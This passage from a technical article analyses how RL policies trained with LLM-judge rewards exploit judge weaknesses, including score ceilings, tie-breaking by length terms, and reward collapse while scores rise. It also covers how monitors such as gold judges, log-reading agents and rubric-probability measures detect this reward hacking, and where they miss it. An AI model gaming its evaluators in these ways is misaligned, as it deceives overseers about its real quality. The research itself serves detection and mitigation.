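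where θ is a quality shared by all the criteria, λ_j is the criterion's sensitivity to it, and ε_j is noise. Suppose a confident style adds δλ_j to every score. The result is λ_j(θ + δ) + ε_j, exactly as if the shared quality had risen by δ. With sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.4, a style that adds 0.4 and 0.2 is indistinguishable from a real improvement of 0.5. Only evidence from outside the scores can tell them apart.

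To test the theory, Cole trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and science problems, with Qwen3.5-27B judging seven criteria, and fitted the model to the judge's grades. He then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. Pass/fail verdicts revealed none of the 14 stretches. With three grades, a sample of 1,024 answers would reveal each stretch at least 96.5% of the time if the observer knew both score distributions exactly. A real monitor would not have that knowledge.

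He also constructed an example of the change that cannot be detected on any scale. Two hypothetical policies had the same rewards and the same probabilities for all 2,187 combinations of grades, although their true accuracies under the model differed by 18 points.

The theory has clear limits in practice. On HealthBench, Cole's model of ordinary improvement predicted the grades less well than assuming no change, perhaps because medical questions are too varied for one shared quality. The exact blind case also did not arise in ordinary training. Four searches among the policies' answers failed to find one, and ten runs that deliberately rewarded presentation over sound reasoning all left visible traces in the grades. The closest candidate raised the reward by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.4, but it met neither the study's criterion for harm nor its criterion for concealment.

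A third grade offers less protection when scores saturate. An observer can locate a cutoff only if answers fall on both sides of it, and the middle grade already made up just 17% of ratings in Cole's data. If nearly every answer gets the top grade, the lower cutoffs provide little information about changes above them.

### Reading a flat score curve

When the average rating levels off very close to the maximum, many groups can be expected to tie. On an integer scale from 1 to 10, every rating below 10 is at least one point short, so an average of 9.9 means that at least 90% of ratings are 10s. At least 43% of groups of eight can then be expected to consist entirely of 10s. An average of 9.5 guarantees only that at least half the ratings are 10s, so there may be almost no tied groups.

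Nothing in the curve identifies the cause. The following measurements help, though the causes can also occur together.

| Measurement | Answers improved | Judge is lenient | Policy exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge rates answers from before training | Lower scores | Scores already near the top | Lower scores |
| An answer key or independent judge scores current answers | High scores | Lower scores from the start | Scores stall or fall as ratings rise |
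| The judge rates answers known to be wrong | Few pass | Many pass from the start | More pass as training proceeds |
| A person reads top-rated answers from several stages | Later ones are better | Quality varies at every stage | Later ones share a feature unrelated to quality |

The first measurement is easy to make because it requires only saved answers. It also detects a judge that changes during training, as the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did, but it can't distinguish improvement from exploitation of the judge.

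Even a few prompts with known answers are valuable. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about the policy's work. The policy's accuracy eventually collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. A result that is too good for the model or the task is also a warning sign of exploitation. In the self-improving agents studied in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), exploited runs in six test suites all reported 100%, while clean baselines scored between 35% and 89%.

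If no answer key exists, the second judge should come from a different model family, should not have supplied the training judge's data, and should sometimes judge without the rubric. It also has to distinguish excellent answers from great ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in this range do the most damage. Such judges are expensive. Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

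Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and calculate how probable those answers would be without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right]$$

The logarithms are averaged over tokens. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it could see it. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Δ shows when progress on the rubric stops, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

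Comparing answers over time in the training logs is another way to detect exploitation. In CHERRL, an LLM agent that searched the logs for emerging patterns found the onset of exploitation in all six cases, and its estimates differed from the reference steps by 20 steps on average. It saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. Simpler monitors that examined 16 checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six cases, and showing them the scores did not help.

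## Whether a ceiling restrains exploitation or invites it

No answer can score above 10 on a ten-point scale, however many of the judge's weaknesses it exploits. This limit could restrain exploitation, because an answer that exploits the judge can't outscore an honest one that gets a 10. It could also invite exploitation, because improving an honest answer that already gets a 10 doesn't raise its score, which leaves other influences to determine what the policy learns.

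### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight contains a feature that always earns a 10 without improving the answer, and the other seven are honest. If the honest answers all get a 9, the exploit has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each honest answer has −0.38. If the honest answers all get a 10, every advantage is zero. If k honest answers get a 10 and the others get a 9, every answer with a 10 has an advantage of

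$$\sqrt{\frac{7-k}{k+1}}$$

The table averages this over the possible values of k.

| Chance that an honest answer gets a 10 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the exploit | +2.65 | +0.93 | +0.23 | +0.03 |

The ceiling therefore protects only prompts on which honest answers already reach it. On harder prompts, GRPO reinforces the exploit at full strength. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, an exploit learned on hard prompts may spread to easy ones, where tied scores provide no signal against it.

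A finer scale can remove the protection or strengthen it. If the judge rates from 1 to 100 and gives the exploit a 99 and the honest answers a 96, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 again. If the judge gives the exploit a 94 instead, its advantage is −2.65.

### Bounded rewards

The experimental case for limits comes mostly from trained reward models, whose scores have no maximum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the reward model's score r with

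$$u = \log \text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. The transformed reward rises almost one-for-one with r for poor answers and flattens for very good ones.

Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With a drift penalty of weight 1, training on raw scores multiplies the model's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01.

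The team trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. The transformed reward led to higher win rates under two evaluators at every level of drift from the starting model. The policy also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm and used sigmoid(r − r_ref), which lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and compared several transformations of the score. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before reinforcement learning, so a figure below 50% means training made the answers worse.

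| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in the 2024 method | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the running mean and so always leave room for higher scores. Fixed caps on the raw score helped, and lower caps led to higher win rates. But a limit alone was not enough. A steeper sigmoid, shifted so that it starts almost flat and then levels off abruptly, still led to reward hacking late in training.

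Fu and colleagues also found that high scores are risky because they are less reliable. The reward model's preference probabilities tracked the verdicts of a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A policy that raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 may therefore gain little real quality.

The sigmoid's benefit was smaller and less consistent with GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit in PPO to steadier training of the learned baseline, which GRPO doesn't have.

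GRPO's normalization is another likely reason. Suppose seven answers score 4 points above the reference and one scores 5 points above it. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.982 and 0.993, which shrinks the gap almost ninetyfold. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the push towards the highest-scoring answer would shrink with it. GRPO does divide, so that answer's advantage is +2.65 with or without the sigmoid.

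An integer ceiling instead gives all eight answers the same score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot restore the differences between them. The integer ceiling is therefore the stricter limit under GRPO, but it works by discarding the judge's ordering of the answers, including any part that was correct.

The two limits also start to take effect at different points. Wang and colleagues set the reference for each prompt, usually at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, and warn that training saturates too early if the reference is too low. On an integer scale, the judge's standard determines how good a response must be to get the top score, so a lenient judge also makes training saturate too early.

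Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the sigmoid reward levels off, because win rates were still high at that point. This advice isn't safe to apply to LLM judges' ratings, because in the experiments with gold judges, quality could fall well before the training score levelled off.

### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang and colleagues recommend the opposite approach in *Chasing the Tail*, which is to make the judge more accurate at the top of the scale. Their theorem starts from a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift:

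$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is its score, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. They measure true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 along which the starting policy's answers are evenly spread. The judge's scores have the same even spread but may put the answers in a different order. If q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the judge scores u, the trained policy's average quality is

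$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

This average equals the policy's win rate against the starting policy. Drift depends only on β, which allows a fair comparison between accurate and inaccurate judges.

The factor e^(u/β) gives most of the weight to the highest scores. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. Applying the formula to a few simple errors gives these win rates:

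| Error in the judge's ordering | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Reverses the order of the worst tenth | 90% | 99% |
| Reverses the order of the best tenth | 89% | 91% |
| Gives the worst 1% of answers the highest scores | 81% | 37% |

Scoring errors among the worst answers make no visible difference. Confusing excellent answers with merely good ones limits the gain, but the policy still improves a lot. Quality collapses when bad answers get the highest scores, as they do in a successful exploit. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, such exploits do much more damage than failing to tell excellent answers from great ones, which is the difficulty they emphasize.

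The even spread of scores rules out ties, so the theorem doesn't directly describe a saturated judge. But the formula for the ideal policy still applies, and it multiplies the probabilities of equally scored answers by the same factor. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers get a 10, and 5% of those are exploits. The exploits can never make up more than 5% of the ideal policy's answers, however weak the drift penalty is. If the judge scored them slightly above the honest answers, or if no honest answer got a 10, their share would approach 100% as the penalty weakened.

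To improve accuracy at the top, Zhang and colleagues refine the rubric for each prompt. GPT-4.1 reads two strong answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or rewrites criteria accordingly. The procedure then scores a pool of answers with the new rubric, picks the top two, and repeats. In one medical example, two answers with the correct diagnosis tied at 18 of 20 points. With the refined rubric, which included a criterion for urgent imaging among other additions, they scored 25 and 22 of 27.

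The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 agreed on which of two strong answers was better.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
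| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four pairs from diverse models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then deteriorated. The most refined rubrics delayed this decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

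GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences. The HealthBench scores are a better check, and they rose too. The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so they can be below 50% even if the rubric does better than chance on the pairs it separates. The improvement may therefore come partly from breaking ties and partly from correcting wrong orderings. The experiment shows that better information about top answers helps, but not whether an uncorrected judge does more harm when its top scores are tied or when they aren't.

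### What decides when the judge's scores tie

When the judge's scores tie, any other term in the reward, such as one for length or format, determines the ranking, as in the lemma about a constant judge. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive the advantage for a reward R + λS, where R is the main score, S measures brevity and λ is its weight:

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R} + \lambda\,(S - \bar{S})}{\text{std}(R + \lambda S)}$$

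The bars mark averages within the group. If R is the same for every rollout, R and λ cancel out, leaving S minus its average, divided by its standard deviation. If eight tied answers have evenly spaced brevity scores, their advantages range from −1.53 to +1.53.

GR³ multiplies the main score by a factor S that falls with length, so length matters little when the score is low. In the GR³ paper's tests, this kept task rewards rising, while additive penalties lowered them. Multiplication offers no protection at the ceiling, because if every answer gets the top score, multiplying by S gives the same advantages as adding it.

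Other reward terms gain influence well before the judge's scores tie completely. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large groups, the correlation between the advantage and a reward term uncorrelated with the others equals that term's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and an uncorrelated format bonus has one of 0.05, their correlations with the advantage are 0.97 and 0.24. If saturation reduces the judge's standard deviation to 0.01, the correlations become 0.20 and 0.98, even with the weights unchanged.

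Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, using a reward that added a readability score to a less variable accuracy score. With GRPO, training favored the more variable score. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the policy eventually stopped using Japanese characters. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Normalizing each score separately before adding them raised this to 68.8%.

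Separate normalization would give a nearly saturated judge its influence back, but it would also amplify one-point errors to full strength.

The other term is sometimes the right one to follow. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge's rating from 0 to 10 and a rubric score with programs that check explicit demands, such as a word limit. If two answers tie on the judge's scores and only one stays within the word limit, the program's result should break the tie.

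### How often length overrules the judge

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often a length term outweighs differences in score. They applied GR³ to stored groups of 16 rollouts from the training of Qwen3-4B and counted the advantages that changed sign. They then repeated the test with four pass-or-fail versions of the scores, which passed either the answers above the group's mean or the top 25%, 50% or 75%.

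| Source of the scores | Signs reversed, original scores | Signs reversed, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 5.1% | 0.10% |
| Rubric judge | 18.6% | 0.15% |
| LLM judge giving one overall score from 0 to 10 | 11.5% | 0.66% |

The original scores led to about 40 times as many reversals on average. To see why, suppose half the answers in a group are 1.5 times the average length and the other half are 0.5 times the average. At the strength used in the test, GR³ divides the long answers' scores by 1.45 and the short answers' scores by 1.15.

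| Scores of long and short answers | After GR³ | Advantage of long answers | Counts as a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.62 and 0.70 | +1 → −1 | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 and 0 | +1 → +1 | No |
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 and 0.87 | 0 → −1 | No |

In the last row, length alone determines what the policy learns, but the count excludes changes from zero. The pass/fail versions also split almost every group into passes and fails, whereas a saturated scale passes every response. The measurements are therefore not evidence that saturated scores protect a policy from length effects. They concern near-ties, since all scores were equal in only 0.61% of the LLM judge's groups.

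The result means that breaking ties with a finer scale may not be enough. If a ten-point scale gives both long and short answers a 9, and a 100-point scale gives the long ones 93 and the short ones 88, GR³ still favours the short answers. The preference now counts as a reversal, although length has no more influence than it had over the tie. The finer score changes what the policy learns only if the length term is small compared with typical score gaps or can't change an advantage's sign.

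Weng and colleagues built a method with the second property. It computes advantages from the quality scores alone, then adds a bonus only to shorter answers whose advantage is already positive, so a tied group gets no bonus. With the trained reward model, the method shortened Qwen3-4B's answers by 32% and kept the full quality gain from training. GR³ kept 75.5% of the gain at a similar length. When the team changed GR³ to set reversed advantages to zero, it kept 86.8%, so the reversals account for part of its loss.

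### An experiment that would separate the two cases

Fu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues agree that a judge's highest scores are a major source of trouble. Limiting those scores is compatible with correcting them, and a developer who can develop better rubrics may want to do both. The two groups disagree about what to do with a judge that nobody has corrected. The better choice depends on how often that judge orders its top-rated answers correctly.

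Ties waste useful information if the judge's expected scores would order the tied answers correctly more than 50% of the time, but they are safer than the judge's ordering if its accuracy is below 50%. GPT-4o's expected scores broke ties correctly 72% of the time on a fixed benchmark, but this figure could fall during training as the policy finds answers that the judge overrates.

Three training runs could test this. All three would use the same judge, rating from 1 to 100, and would treat scores up to 90 identically. The first run would count all scores above 90 as ties, the second would keep the judge's order, and the third would rank those responses by an answer key or a trusted gold judge instead. Researchers could plant a known exploit, as the CHERRL experiments did, and count how often each policy uses it.

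If the ceiling restrains exploitation, the first policy should use the exploit less than the second and give better answers. If the ceiling mainly wastes information, the second policy should give better answers. The third run would show how much a developer could gain by correcting the judge.

The comparison must hold drift from the starting policy equal, because a run with many tied groups learns more slowly and may exploit the judge less for that reason alone. It should also separate prompts on which honest answers scored above 90 before training from harder ones, since the ceiling can protect only the easier prompts. Repeating the runs without dividing by the standard deviation would show how much of the harm comes from GRPO amplifying small score gaps. Adding a small length bonus to all three would show whether the bonus drives training once the judge's scores tie.
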